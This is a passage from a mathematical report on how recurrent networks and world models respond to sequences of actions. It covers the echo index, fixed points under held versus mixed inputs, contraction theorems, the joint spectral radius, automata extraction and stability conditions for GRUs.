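in which each u is a random number between −1 and 1 and γ sets the strength of the input. Without input, the unit has stable fixed points near −0.17 and 0.17. The formula for the folds of a tanh unit puts the thresholds at about ±0.00066.

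With γ = 0.0006, the input never reached a fold, and ten runs from different starting states settled into two responses, one on each side of zero. With γ = 0.01, all ten runs ended in a single response that switched between the ghosts of the two fixed points. With γ = 0.05, the runs again ended in a single response, but it moved around zero without staying on either side.

The unit can therefore store one bit under the weakest input but loses it under the two stronger ones. The loss can be slow. At γ = 0.01, the standard formula for random escape from a shallow well gives an average of tens of thousands of steps between switches, so a simulation of 1,000 steps would usually show two responses even though the echo index is 1. A new policy that chooses larger actions could weaken a world model's memory in the same way, and a short test might not reveal it.

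### A trained network with two responses

Their largest experiment used a 500-neuron network that had to copy one of two continuous signals, depending on the context. Brief "on" and "off" pulses, each with a probability of 0.01 per step, set the context. One output had to hold the current context as +1 or −1, and the network fed this output back into itself. The other had to copy the first signal when the context was "on" and the second when it was "off". Training used 10,000 steps and testing another 5,000.

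After training, Ceni and colleagues switched off the pulses, kept the two signals running and started the network from 100 random states. Every run converged to one of two responses, one for each context. The signals keep changing the state, so neither response resembles a fixed point, but runs within the same context became indistinguishable.

This is good evidence that the network solves the task with two coexisting responses, but it doesn't prove that the echo index is 2. If a third response had a basin filling 3% of the state space, 100 random starts would miss it about one time in 20. The result also covers only one input sequence, which has no pulses. If the pulses work as intended, an "on" pulse moves the network to the "on" response whatever the previous context. If pulses arrived at least once every fixed number of steps, trajectories from all starting states would converge and the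 echo index would be 1. The action that writes to a memory also erases its previous content, so a network whose memory works will have different echo indices under different admissible sequences.

### When is a change to the sequence small?

If a network has echo index 2 under one action sequence, one would like to know whether it also has echo index 2 under similar sequences. The answer depends on how one measures similarity. The uniform distance between two sequences u and v is the largest difference at any single step. The product distance gives less weight to steps further from time 0:

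d(u, v) = Σ |u[k] − v[k]| / 2^|k|, summed over all k.

Ceni and colleagues prove that, in tanh networks and similar ones where every unit receives some input, every bounded input sequence has sequences with echo index 1 arbitrarily close to it under the product distance.

The proof keeps the original inputs from step −M to step M and replaces all the others with very large ones. Large inputs push every unit onto the flat part of the tanh curve, where differences between states shrink. All pasts therefore lead to a single state by step −M. The network then follows one path through the unchanged window, and after step M the large inputs again bring all states together. If M is 20 and the replaced inputs differ from the originals by up to 10, the product distance between the two input sequences is at most 0.00002.

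So under the product distance, an echo index of 2 or more is never stable. Ceni and colleagues add that, by a similar argument, the sequences with no defined echo index are also dense. They consider the uniform distance more suitable for studying noise because it limits the disturbance at every step. A stable fixed point under a held input then becomes a uniformly attracting solution if all disturbances are small enough. For the tanh unit with weight 1.5 and no input, the two responses persist under any sequence of disturbances that stays within a fixed bound below 0.2075.

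Density also does not determine probability. The rational numbers are dense among the real numbers, but a number drawn uniformly from an interval is rational with probability zero.

The density proof needs very large inputs, which an agent with a limited set of actions may not have. An action can replace them if holding it brings all states together. For example, with recurrent weight 2 and allowed inputs of 0 and 1, holding u = 1 leads every state to 0.995, so u = 1 can replace the large inputs before and after the window. But with weight 1.5 and inputs between −0.1 and 0.1, the two responses stay separate under every allowed sequence.

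Measuring the echo index under sampled action sequences can refute a claim about all admissible sequences but can't prove one. For example, a single sequence that merges two memories refutes the claim that the model never confuses them. The claim that the model always forgets its starting state is false if any sequence keeps two responses apart, and that sequence may be as simple as holding a neutral action. A proof needs a property that every update has under every admissible action, such as contraction or a region that no action can make the state leave.

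### How much of the state space the responses fill

Even if every sequence has a unique response, the responses to all admissible sequences together can occupy a large part of the state space. Fadera (2025), in *On the dimension of pullback attractors in recurrent neural networks*, measures the size of this set by its box-counting dimension. A set has dimension d if the number of balls of radius ε needed to cover it grows like ε⁻ᵈ as ε shrinks. A curve has dimension 1, and a solid region in the state space of a network with N units has dimension N.

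For smooth networks, the set of all states on the pullback attractor has a dimension no greater than the largest dimension under any one sequence plus the dimension of the set of sequences. With the echo state property, each sequence allows only one state at a time, so the first of these dimensions is zero. If the inputs are trajectories of a three-dimensional system that is invertible and not too abrupt in either direction of time, such a network's states form a set of dimension at most 3, even with thousands of units.

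The result changes when inputs can vary freely at every step. Fadera proves that the responses fill a solid region of the full state space if the allowed inputs include a small solid region, the network contracts, and the inputs can push the state in every direction over several steps. The proof uses periodic inputs with a period long enough to provide at least as many adjustable numbers as the network has units. Small changes to those numbers move the response in all directions.

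In simulations with periodic inputs, networks of 5, 10 and 15 units gave estimated dimensions of 4.4, 9.1 and 13.3. Fadera also drove networks of 10 to 30 units with two chaotic systems, whose own estimated dimensions were 2.08 and 1.85. The upper bound failed in most settings where the largest singular value of the recurrent weights exceeded 1. Fadera suggests that the networks may have lost the echo state property in those settings.

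A world model's rollouts under a single policy may therefore visit only a small part of the states that arbitrary actions can reach. A safety test that checks only the visited states does not cover the rest.

Fadera's full-dimension result doesn't apply to a finite set of actions, because such a set contains no solid region. Suppose instead that a network receives one of K actions at each step and every update multiplies distances by at most μ, where μ < 1. The last n actions can form Kⁿ histories, and each history confines the state to a region whose size shrinks like μⁿ. The attractor's dimension is therefore at most ln K / ln(1/μ). With 25 actions, this bound is 4.6 for μ = 0.5 and 31 for μ = 0.9, so slow forgetting can spread the states over many dimensions even when there are few actions.

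### Where the echo index fails

The echo index counts only responses that attract whole neighbourhoods and stay apart. Chaotic responses don't qualify, because nearby states on them separate. Neither does an oscillation on a smooth closed loop, if states at different positions on the loop never converge. The clocks that DelMastro and colleagues found in their day-and-night networks could be oscillations of this kind when the input is held constant. Responses that come ever closer to each other don't qualify either, because they don't stay apart. Ceni and colleagues call the index indefinite in all these cases.

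The number of responses can also be infinite. *Transitions in echo index and dependence on input repetitions* (Ashwin and Ceni, 2023) gives an example of two one-dimensional maps that each have a single stable fixed point but produce infinitely many attracting solutions when the input alternates between them.

Even when the index exists, it describes behavior over infinite time, so a finite run can show more responses than the index counts. Ashwin and Ceni estimated the index for a two-unit network whose input switched at random between two values. They started from 50 states and counted the clusters of final states. After 100 steps, the runs had not collapsed into one or two clusters. After 1,000 steps, they mostly had, but some cases still showed two clusters only because the run was too short. After 2,000 steps, there was a clear boundary between index 1 and index 2. Its location was affected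 by how often the inputs repeated.

Rollouts in a world model are much shorter than that. If each update reduces the distance between two states by 1%, the echo index is 1, but 86% of the initial distance remains after 15 steps. For a rollout of fixed length, the more useful number is the largest distance that can remain between two runs at the end, over all allowed starting states and admissible action sequences.

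## Why held actions do not predict the response to mixed sequences

Knowing every fixed point under every held action, along with its eigenvalues and basin, is not enough to determine how the network responds to a mixed sequence. Applying the update map f with each action in turn gives the response to any sequence, but the attractors of the held-input maps contain much less information than the maps themselves. An attractor shows where the state ends up after many repeats of one action, and under a mixed sequence the state may never come near any of these attractors.

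### Two actions that each erase the state

Take a linear network with two units, in which the action selects one of two matrices:

A = [[0, 2], [0, 0]] and B = [[0, 0], [2, 0]].

Suppose one action applies the matrix A, which sends the state (x₁, x₂) to (2x₂, 0), and another applies B, which sends it to (0, 2x₁). Applying either matrix twice gives (0, 0) from any starting state, so zero is the only fixed point under each held action. All the eigenvalues of both matrices are zero, which is the most stable result an eigenvalue test can give. But if the state starts at (1, 0), B moves it to (0, 2) and A then moves it to (4, 0). The product AB has an eigenvalue of 4, and the state keeps doubling in size at every step as the two actions alternate.

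If we replace B with a second copy of A, each held action still sends every state to zero in two steps, but no sequence produces growth. The original and modified networks have identical attractors, basins and eigenvalues under held actions, but alternating the actions produces growth only in the original. A method that uses only these held-action properties therefore cannot correctly predict how both networks respond to alternation.

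The eigenvalues miss the growth because each matrix doubles one component of the state and moves it to where a repeat of the same matrix would delete it. The other matrix doubles it again instead. (The largest growth rate per step over all sequences, here 2, is the joint spectral radius, which matters for contraction bounds.)

Switching between actions can also stabilise a model. The matrices diag(2, 0.1) and diag(0.1, 2) each drive almost every state away from zero when held, but alternating them multiplies the state by 0.2 every two steps.

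Random testing would probably miss the growth under A and B. Of the 1,048,576 possible sequences of 20 actions, only two alternate throughout. From a start of (1, 1), these two multiply the size of the nonzero component by about a million. All the others contain the same action twice in a row and end at exactly zero.

An ordinary tanh network can behave in much the same way, with actions that only add to each unit's input. Let

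x₁[t+1] = tanh(2x₂[t] + u₁) and x₂[t+1] = tanh(2x₁[t] + u₂),

where action a is u = (0, −10) and action b is u = (−10, 0). The −10 pins one unit near −1, whatever the other unit was doing. If action a is held, every starting state reaches about (−0.964, −1) within two steps, and action b gives the mirror image. But if a and b alternate, starting with a, the first unit copies the sign of the second, the second copies it back, and so on. The network remembers that sign forever, at a strength of 0.958. It forgets the sign as soon as an action repeats. A fixed-point search under each held action would find one strongly stable point and no sign of any memory.

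### Inputs that cancel when they alternate

The single tanh unit with recurrent weight 1.5 behaves similarly without any pinning. As we saw for cyclic actions, it has one attractor when the input is held at 0.3 or at −0.3, but two stable responses, mirror images of each other, when the inputs alternate. The input changes before the unit can settle, so the unit behaves roughly as if it received the average input, zero, which also gives it two attractors.

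This effect persists well beyond the folds at ±0.2075. When the input alternates between U and −U, one symmetric response always exists, moving between states p and −p. Two other responses exist as long as the symmetric one is unstable, which requires the slope 1.5(1 − p²) to be above 1 and therefore p to be below 0.577. Solving p = tanh(U − 1.5p) at p = 0.577 gives U = 1.52, so strict alternation preserves the two other responses up to an amplitude more than seven times the fold threshold.

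So when the input magnitude is below 0.2075, the unit keeps two stable responses under every sequence of these two inputs. Between 0.2075 and 1.52, it keeps two under strict alternation but only one if each input lasts long enough. This fits Ashwin and Ceni's account, in which a network has as many stable responses under weak inputs as it has attractors without input, and only one under strong inputs. For inputs in between, the number depends on the sequence. Ceni and colleagues define the echo index set as the set of all numbers of stable responses that occur across the admissible sequences. For inputs of ±0.3, it contains at least 1 and 2.

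### From one attractor each to infinitely many

How badly can the count of held-input attractors fail? Ashwin and Ceni construct two maps with one attracting fixed point each and infinitely many when they alternate. They start from a function f with

f(x) = x + x² sin(π/x) for |x| < 1, and f(0) = 0,

and continue it outside this interval with straight lines of slope ½. The two maps are f₀(x) = f(x) + 1 and f₁(x) = f(x − 1). Holding f₀ takes every state to 3, and holding f₁ takes every state to −2. (The paper gives the second point as 2, but the formula yields −2.)

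Applying f₀ and then f₁ gives f(f(x) + 1 − 1) = f(f(x)), because the two shifts cancel. When either action is held, its shift moves the state away from zero, so the response to held actions doesn't reveal how f behaves near zero.

The number of attractors is easiest to check if x³ replaces x² in the formula. Then f leaves every point x = 1/n unchanged, and for even n its slope there is 1 − π/n, which is always between −1 and 1. The points 1/2, 1/4, 1/6 and so on therefore attract nearby states. The replacement also makes the slope of f continuous at zero. The original slope is discontinuous there, although the paper's theorems assume smooth maps.

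In Ashwin and Ceni's simulations, two repeats of each map were enough to restore a single response. They suggest that every sequence except perpetual alternation may then have echo index 1. That seems slightly too strong, because a sequence can start alternating later and never stop, and from then on states on either side of a repelling point stay apart.

In a standard tanh network or GRU, a repeating sequence can have only finitely many attracting responses with the same period as the sequence. This is because the composed map for one period is analytic (a convergent power series describes it near every point), and an analytic map has only finitely many attracting fixed points in a closed and bounded region. This argument doesn't limit the number of responses with longer periods, because analytic maps in two or more dimensions can have infinitely many attracting orbits of ever longer periods.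 The example is useful mainly because it rules out any general bound on the number of responses in terms of the number of held-input attractors.

### When enough repeats make held actions informative

Ashwin and Ceni also prove a positive result. If every action repeats often enough before the next one starts, the held-input attractors and basins do give a lower bound on the echo index. They consider a finite set of actions and assume that:

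- Each held-input map is smooth and flattens no solid region to zero volume.
- Each map has finitely many stable fixed points, with all eigenvalues strictly inside the unit circle.
- The basins of these fixed points fill the state space, apart from a set of zero volume.
- Every attractor of one action lies inside a basin of each other action, never on a boundary.

The third assumption excludes actions that lead to oscillation or chaos when held. The fourth allows the basin checks between pairs of actions to be collected into a lookup table. For each attractor of the old action, the table gives the attractor that the state reaches if the new action is held. Looking up each change of action in turn then gives a sequence of attractors for an action sequence.

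The proof places a small ball around every attractor. Near a stable fixed point, enough repeats of its action shrink all distances by any chosen factor, say one half. If the balls are small enough, then when the action changes, the ball around the old attractor lies inside the basin of one of the new action's attractors. Enough repeats of the new action therefore carry the whole ball into the ball around that attractor and halve its size. Because there are finitely many actions and attractors, a single number of repeats, m, is enough for every case.

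Suppose every run of identical actions lasts at least m steps. Each run then maps one ball into the next and halves its size. As we start the balls further in the past, the set of states they can reach by now shrinks to a single state. That state lies on an entire solution that attracts its neighbours, and there is one such solution for each sequence of attractors. By the theorem, if there are E different sequences of attractors, the echo index is at least E.

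Two sequences of attractors may differ in the past and merge when a later action sends both to the same attractor. Their solutions then approach each other, which the definition of the echo index excludes. The count E should therefore include only sequences that never merge.

The theorem gives only a lower bound because composing maps can create new attractors near a basin boundary. But the echo index is exactly 1 if at least one of the actions has a single fixed point to which all states converge at a uniform rate. Each long run of that action then brings all states into one small ball, whatever happened before.

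### How many repeats are enough?

Ashwin and Ceni prove that some number of repeats is sufficient but give no formula for it. For the tanh unit with inputs of ±0.3, direct calculation shows that 12 is enough. After 12 steps at −0.3, a state that starts at 0.936, its resting value under the positive input, falls to −0.809. From then on, any two states enter each new run within 0.13 of each other, and every run of 12 or more steps shrinks the distance between them by at least 8%. Every sequence whose runs all last at least 12 steps therefore has a single response.

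Runs of 11 steps are too short for the two responses to merge. If each input lasts exactly 11 steps, one response falls from 0.936 to −0.55 and climbs back, while the other rises from −0.936 to 0.55 and falls back. Both cross zero, so the sign of the state no longer shows which response the unit is following. The threshold for merging is close to the 14 steps that the ghost formula gives for the passage at u = −0.3. We would expect this, since the responses can merge only if the state gets past the ghost.

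If a fair coin chose between the two inputs at every step, a run of 12 identical inputs would first appear after 4,095 steps on average. Other stretches dominated by one input could bring the responses together sooner. The responses eventually merge with probability one, but a short test can easily end while there are still two.

Ashwin and Ceni's simulation, in which 50 starting states took up to 2,000 steps to form clear clusters, has a similar threshold. Its network has two units that don't interact. The first has a recurrent weight of 0.5, and the effect of its starting state fades under any input. The second has a recurrent weight of 1.75, which puts its folds at inputs of ±0.362. It has two attractors when it receives 0.05 from one of the network's two inputs, and one attractor and a ghost when it receives −0.5 from the other.

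Moving the entire upper half of the state space into the lower half took about 30 repeats of the second input. Iterating the second unit by hand gives 29 steps from the top and 27 from the upper attractor of the first input. Much of this delay comes from the network's slow update, which moves the state only a quarter of the way to its new value at each step. With full updates, the state takes eight steps to cross from the upper attractor.

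In the random sequences, each run of the first input lasted at most 40 steps, and each run of the second lasted at least one. The experiments varied the minimum length for the first input and the maximum for the second. When the second input's maximum exceeded 30 steps, the simulations always showed a single response if they ran long enough. With shorter maxima, two responses could survive if the first input lasted long enough each time. When the first input was too brief, some sequences had one response even though the second input never lasted 30 steps, presumably because the state had not climbed back before the second input pushed it down again.

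When the inputs repeated in a fixed cycle, the boundary between one and two responses was sharp. Ashwin and Ceni conjecture that the random cases approach the same boundary as the simulation time grows. A 15-step world-model rollout is too short to contain any of the runs that merge the responses in this network.

The condition on repeats is hard for an agent to meet. Repeats are counted in model updates, not environment steps. If an agent can choose a new action at every update, its minimum run is one, and the theorem gives no guarantee unless one repeat is enough.

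### Loops, cycles and words in automata

Researchers who train recurrent networks to imitate finite-state machines face the same problem in a simpler setting. A finite-state machine has a short list of states and a table that gives the next state for each state and input symbol. If the symbols are actions, a held action is one symbol repeated, and a mixed sequence is a word made of different symbols.

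Tino, Horne and colleagues, in *Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, consider a network that imitates a finite state machine exactly. They group all hidden states that would produce the same outputs for every future input, so each machine state corresponds to a region of hidden states. If a symbol keeps the machine in state q, which they call a loop, the map for that symbol must send the region for q into itself. If repeating a symbol takes the machine around a cycle of m states, applying that symbol's map m times must send each of the m regions into itself.

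In their experiments, the attractors in these regions matched the machines' loops and cycles. They trained a network with two recurrent units on a machine with states A, B and C and symbols a and b. The symbol a has loops at A and C, and its map had an attracting fixed point in the region for each of those states. The symbol b has a loop at C and swaps A with B. Its map had an attracting fixed point in the region for C and an attracting two-step orbit that alternated between the regions for A and B. In another network, with three recurrent units, a cycle of five states appeared as an attracting orbit of period five.

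An invariant region need not contain an attracting fixed point, and Tino and colleagues prove that it does only under further conditions, including sufficiently large weights. Training also has to create these attractors. Networks usually start with small weights and a single basin, so they must pass through several bifurcations before they can imitate a machine with several loops, as Tino, Horne and Giles point out in *Fixed Points in Two-Neuron Discrete Time Recurrent Networks*.

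In *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation*, Casey (1996) proves that a network performing a finite-state computation must organise its state space to mimic the smallest machine that can perform it. According to *DTRNN based on sigmoid units*, a textbook treatment of the result, if the computation is robust, the regions of state space that represent the machine's states are closed, have some volume and don't overlap. Tino and colleagues add that when the network has to tolerate small amounts of noise, Casey's theory implies that every loop in the machine has a corresponding attractor. In *Correction to Proof*, Casey later withdrew the original proof of one corollary, which says that noisy networks of finite size can perform only finite-state computations, because the proof relied on more than the theorem stated.

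Suppose every symbol's map sends each state's region into the region of the next state in the machine's table. Then the composed map for a word sends each state's region into the region of the state the word leads to. If a word returns the machine to state q, its composed map therefore sends the region for q into itself, even if no single symbol has a loop or a cycle at q.

A machine that checks whether two actions strictly alternate has three states: "expects a", "expects b" and "error". The correct action moves it from one of the first two states to the other, and a repeated action sends it to "error", where it stays. If either action is held, the machine ends in the error state. A network that imitates this machine would have its held-input attractors in the error region, so a fixed-point search would miss the "expects a" and "expects b" states, which are stable only under the words ab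 and ba. The matrices A and B have the same structure, with zero as the error state.

Methods that extract a machine from a trained network can find such states because they use mixed sequences from the start. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) describes a method that treats the hidden state after each input sequence as a state of the machine. If two sequences lead to the same hidden state, the method merges their machine states, because every later input will affect both in the same way.

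Extraction can fail to show that a state doesn't last. Tino and colleagues note that one can extract the correct machine from a network that fails on long inputs. In such a network, a region acts as a state of the machine at first but gradually stops doing so as a symbol repeats. A slow point could cause this, for example. Holding one symbol for a long run can reveal the problem, though it can miss states that short mixed words reveal.

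### One map or a whole family of maps

*Algebraic Emergence of Effective Theories in Canonical Recurrent Motifs* (Dehghani, 2026) develops this argument for small models of brain circuits. When the input is held fixed, a circuit applies the same map f at every step, so running it longer produces only the powers f, f², f³ and so on. If every state settles under f, it also settles under each of these powers. When the input can change, the circuit can produce the map generated by any word, or sequence of inputs. These maps, together with the map that changes nothing, form the circuit's transition monoid.

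One of the circuits has two competing populations of neurons and a pool of neurons that inhibits both. Each of the three is either on or off, which gives eight states, and there are four possible inputs. When any one input is held, every state ends at a fixed point. Composing the maps for the four inputs in all possible orders gives 326 different maps, 49 of which contain a cycle.

The shortest word with a cycle is a balanced input followed by an input that favours the first population. Repeating this word brings all eight states into a pair in which the first population is on and the second is off. The two states in the pair differ only in whether the inhibitory pool is on. Each application of the word switches the circuit from one state to the other, so the circuit repeats every four steps although the input repeats every two. Two copies of the circuit that start in different states of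 the pair therefore never reach the same state, even though they receive the same inputs. Holding either input constant would have brought them to the same state.

Dehghani then lets the winning population control a second circuit, which has four states and adjusts the strength of neural responses. Dehghani checks all 65,536 possible rules for how the first circuit's eight states could set the second circuit's input. No map contains a cycle when the input is held constant, but under every rule some sequence of inputs creates one. Under 65,278 of the rules, at least one cycle changes the states of both circuits together. No cycle does this when the two circuits run without a connection.

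These are exact results about very small models, and Dehghani cautions that they depend on how one divides continuous activity into discrete states. They show that switching can easily create cycles in such models, but not how often it does so in trained networks. To apply the method to a world model, an analyst would first need a finite summary of its hidden states that stays accurate under every word.

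An analyst also has to look for new fixed points of the composed maps, as well as new cycles. The machine that checks for alternation generates only six maps: the one that changes nothing, a, b, ab, ba, and one that sends every state to "error". None of them contains a cycle, so a search for cycles would not distinguish the mixed sequences from the held actions. But ab and ba each keep one of the working states fixed, which neither a nor b does. With 25 actions there are 390,625 sequences of four actions, so checking sequences one at a time soon becomes impractical.

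## Contraction bounds that hold for every action sequence

One can bound every action sequence by checking a single update under every admissible input. If every update shrinks the distance between any two states by at least a fixed factor, then so does every sequence, because a sequence is one update after another. The matrices A and B from the previous section fail this test because each can double a distance, even though applying either one repeatedly erases the state.

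### The theorem and its proof

Ceni and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem about a closed and bounded set Q of hidden states. It has three conditions:

- Every admissible input sends Q into itself.
- Q is convex, so the straight line between any two states in Q stays inside Q.
- For every state in Q and every admissible input, the norm of the Jacobian J (the most it can stretch any vector) is at most μ, with μ below 1.

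Every admissible sequence then has exactly one entire solution in Q.

To prove this, take two states x and y in Q and move along the line from one to the other. The next state changes by at most μ times the distance covered, so

|f(x, u) − f(y, u)| ≤ μ |x − y|.

Both new states are in Q again, so the same bound applies to the next update, whatever its input. After k updates, the two runs are at most μᵏD apart, where D is the largest distance within Q. Any two entire solutions that stay in Q under the same input sequence were at most D apart k steps ago, so they are at most μᵏD apart now. This holds for every k, so they are the same solution. At least one such solution exists, by the same argument with nested sets of possible states that we used for the whole state space.

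If the solution stays in the interior of Q, it attracts neighbouring solutions uniformly and counts towards the echo index. When Q is the whole state space, the index is 1.

The theorem also limits how much the starting state can affect the state after a fixed number of steps. With μ = 0.9, at most 21% of the initial distance between two runs remains after 15 steps, for any action sequence.

### Small inputs and large inputs

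In a network of the form tanh(Wx + Bu), the Jacobian with respect to the state x is SW, where S is the diagonal matrix of tanh slopes, which never exceed 1. If W has norm below 1, the network contracts everywhere under every input. A network that can store information under a neutral input can't meet this condition, but the theorem may still apply to part of its state space or input range.

As we saw for the echo index, stable fixed points persist under small variations in the input. The theorem also bounds how far the response can move. Suppose that under a held input, each update multiplies the distance from nearby states to the fixed point by a factor M < 1, and that varying the input moves the next state by at most γ. If γ is small enough, a ball around the fixed point satisfies all three conditions. Each input sequence has one response in this ball, which stays within γ/(1 − M) of the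 original fixed point. A network with n such fixed points therefore has at least n responses to each sequence.

For the tanh unit with recurrent weight w = 1.5, we can find the regions exactly. If all inputs lie between −0.1 and 0.1, the upper fixed point is lowest at u = −0.1, where it equals 0.801. Every input in this range maps the interval from 0.801 to 1 into itself, and the slope there is at most 0.54. The same holds for the mirror-image interval, so the unit keeps its two responses under every such input sequence. When the inputs can reach ±0.2, the bound on the slope rises to 0.87, and it tends to 1 as the input limit approaches the fold at 0.2075.

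Large inputs have the opposite effect, because they push the unit onto the flat part of the tanh curve. If |u| exceeds w, the total input wx + u has magnitude at least |u| − w for every state between −1 and 1. The slope is then below 1 on the whole interval if

|u| > w + atanh(√(1 − 1/w)).

For w = 1.5, the threshold is 2.16, more than ten times the fold value, even though any constant input beyond the fold leaves only one attractor. The threshold is much higher because the bound requires contraction from every state at every step.

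Combining a bound on the state with a bound on the slope closes much of this gap. If every input is at least 0.3, the state is above 0.577 after 12 steps from any starting point and stays there, and the slope in that region is at most 0.49. Each such input sequence therefore has a single response, even though some individual updates move states apart.

For larger networks, Ceni and colleagues require that large inputs reach every unit. Inputs must also avoid directions in which a unit's input weights cancel, because a larger input in such a direction does not saturate that unit. If an action feeds into only half the units, differences in state may persist in the other half.

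### Two strips, two responses

Ceni and colleagues also apply the theorem to a network whose two responses never merge. The network has two units that don't interact, with recurrent weights of 0.5 and 1.5. Each update moves the state a quarter of the way to its new tanh value. At every step, the input is either (0.25, 0.15) or (−0.25, −0.15).

The first unit always contracts. The slope of the second unit's update is

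1 + ⅛(1 − 3 tanh²(1.5x₂ ± 0.15)),

which is below 1 when 1.5x₂ ± 0.15 has magnitude above 0.658. For both inputs, this holds when x₂ is above about 0.54 or below about −0.54. Each input also sends each of these two strips into itself. Applying the theorem to each strip gives two responses under every sequence of the two inputs, whether they alternate, repeat or arrive at random.

The contraction is very weak at the edge of a strip. Moving the edge to 0.75 still leaves a region that both inputs map into itself, with a contraction factor of 0.914.

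The example also shows why Q must be convex. The two strips together satisfy the other two conditions but contain two responses. A line from one strip to the other crosses the middle, where the update pushes states apart.

Another calculation rules out a third stable response. When x₂ is between −0.325 and 0.325, the update increases distances in x₂ under either input, so at any time only one value of x₂ can lead to a trajectory that stays in this band forever. Once x₂ leaves the band, every update moves it towards the nearer strip. The echo index is therefore exactly 2 for every sequence.

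### Measuring distance differently

Whether an update contracts depends on how we measure distance. For example, repeatedly applying the linear map that sends (x₁, x₂) to (0.5x₁ + 2x₂, 0.5x₂) brings every state toward zero, but the first step takes (0, 1) to (2, 0.5), which has a greater Euclidean length. If we instead measure a state's size by the larger of |x₁| and 10|x₂|, every update reduces it to at most 0.7 times its previous value.

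Converting back to ordinary units introduces a constant. In this example, the largest coordinate difference after k steps is at most 10 × 0.7ᵏ times the initial one. *BoBDeLaN* (2026), a study of robot control, includes such a constant in its definition of contraction, which requires the distance after k steps to be at most Kρᵏ times its initial value, with K at least 1. For short rollouts, K can matter as much as ρ. With K = 10 and ρ = 0.7, the bound guarantees no shrinkage before the seventh step.

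Ceni and colleagues prove the small-input result for fixed points near which ordinary distances shrink, and expect it to hold for other stable fixed points. A suitable norm also extends the result to those points, because J contracts in some norm whenever all its eigenvalues lie inside the unit circle.

The same norm has to shrink under every admissible input. The matrix A sends (x₁, x₂) to (2x₂, 0), so it shrinks the larger of |x₁| and 10|x₂| by a factor of at least 5. The matrix B sends (x₁, x₂) to (0, 2x₁), so it shrinks the larger of 10|x₁| and |x₂| by at least the same factor. No single norm shrinks under both matrices, because alternating them can make the state grow.

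A common Lyapunov function generalises this idea. This function V is zero at the origin and positive elsewhere, and it decreases at every step under each map. One often tries the quadratic form V(x) = xᵀPx, which decreases under every matrix Aᵢ if each AᵢᵀPAᵢ − P is negative definite. *Algebraic Relaxations and Hardness Results in Polynomial Optimization and Lyapunov Analysis* (2012) formulates the search for P as a semidefinite program, a kind of convex optimisation that standard software can solve. If the search fails, the system may still be stable. When every sequence of the matrices leads to zero, some norm is a common Lyapunov function, but it need not be quadratic. *Lower Bounds on Complexity of Lyapunov Functions for Switched Linear Systems* (2015) proves that commonly used types of Lyapunov function may have to be arbitrarily complex, even in a fixed number of dimensions. It adds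 that different types often succeed on different problems, so trying several is worthwhile.

### The exact growth rate and why it is hard to compute

For a finite set of matrices, the joint spectral radius gives the exact worst-case growth rate per step. It is

ρ = lim max ‖A[i₁] A[i₂] … A[iₖ]‖^(1/k) as k → ∞,

where the maximum covers all products of k matrices from the set. Every sequence brings every state to zero if and only if ρ is below 1.

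For any length k, the largest norm among products of k matrices, raised to the power 1/k, is an upper bound on ρ, and the largest eigenvalue magnitude among those products, raised to the same power, is a lower bound. For A and B, the norms at k = 1 give an upper bound of 2, and the eigenvalue 4 of AB gives a lower bound of √4 = 2, so ρ = 2. Multiplying both matrices by 0.45 would reduce ρ to 0.9 and make every sequence stable.

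ρ can be harder to compute than this. *Algebraic Relaxations* cites a proof by Blondel and Tsitsiklis that no algorithm can decide, for every pair of matrices, whether ρ is at most 1. If ρ is below 1, checking longer products will eventually confirm it, because at some length all the products have norms below 1. But that length may be very large, and with 25 actions each extra step multiplies the number of products by 25.

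These tools also apply to nonlinear networks. Each step multiplies the difference between two runs by an average of the Jacobians along the line between them. If every input maps a convex region into itself, a bound on all products of Jacobians from that region therefore also bounds how the difference between runs there grows or shrinks. This bound is conservative because it covers products that no actual trajectory would produce.

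Using more information about the network makes the bounds less conservative. *Contracting Neural Networks* (2026) notes that some recent conditions assume only that the activation function never increases distances. Functions such as tanh also never decrease as their input rises, and ignoring this can exclude networks that do contract. In *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory*, Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2026) find that for activations of this kind, continuous-time models allow the largest set of weights.

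Step size affects contraction, as it did the stability of small GRUs. The continuous-time unit dx/dt = −x + tanh(−3x) contracts because the slope of its right-hand side stays between −4 and −1. If the same unit is updated in steps of size δ, it contracts only when δ is below ½.

### Conditions for gated units

Bonassi, Farina and Scattolini (2020), in *On the stability properties of Gated Recurrent Units neural networks*, give a condition that one can check directly from a GRU's weights. It applies when all inputs and hidden states lie between −1 and 1. In this report's notation, with update gate g, reset gate r and proposal c, the condition is

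‖U_c‖ (r_max + ¼‖U_r‖) + ¼ (1 + c_max) ‖U_g‖ / g_min < 1.

Here U_c, U_r and U_g are the recurrent weight matrices for the proposal and the two gates, and ‖·‖ is a matrix's largest row sum of absolute values. The other quantities are bounds on the gates and the proposal over all allowed states and inputs.

The terms correspond to the ways a difference between two hidden states can persist. A fraction 1 − g of the difference carries over directly. The difference also changes the proposal, both through U_c and through the reset gate. Finally, it changes the update gate, which controls how each unit mixes its old state with its proposal. These two values can differ by up to 1 + c_max. The factor ¼ is the maximum slope of the logistic function that produces the gate values.

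Dividing by g_min makes the condition hard to satisfy. If an update gate can close to 0.01 and c_max is near 1, the last term is about 50‖U_g‖, so the gate can hardly depend on the hidden state if the condition is to hold. If U_g and U_r are zero, the condition can still hold when gates nearly close, but contraction may be slow. With g_min = 0.01 and ‖U_c‖ r_max = 0.5, the guaranteed factor is 0.995 per step, so up to 61% of an initial difference between two hidden states can remain after 100 steps.

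The condition guarantees incremental input-to-state stability, which also covers runs with different inputs. The distance between two runs is then at most the sum of a term that fades with time and a term that depends on the largest difference between their inputs. If each update contracts by μ and the input difference moves the next state by at most d, this sum is

μᵏD + d/(1 − μ).

In a Dreamer-style model, the second term matters because two imagined runs with the same actions but different latents need not converge, even if the GRU contracts for every fixed pair of latent and action. If the mean m(h) replaces the latent, the extra term in the Jacobian adds to the contraction factor, and the total must still be below 1 to guarantee convergence. No such bound holds if the most likely latent is used instead, because it jumps as h changes.

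Bonassi and colleagues tested their condition on a simulated system of four water tanks and two pumps. They trained GRUs with three layers of seven units, with and without a loss term that penalized violations of the condition. The stable network reached an average fit of 97.05%, compared with 97.21% without the penalty, and needed 640 training epochs instead of 383.

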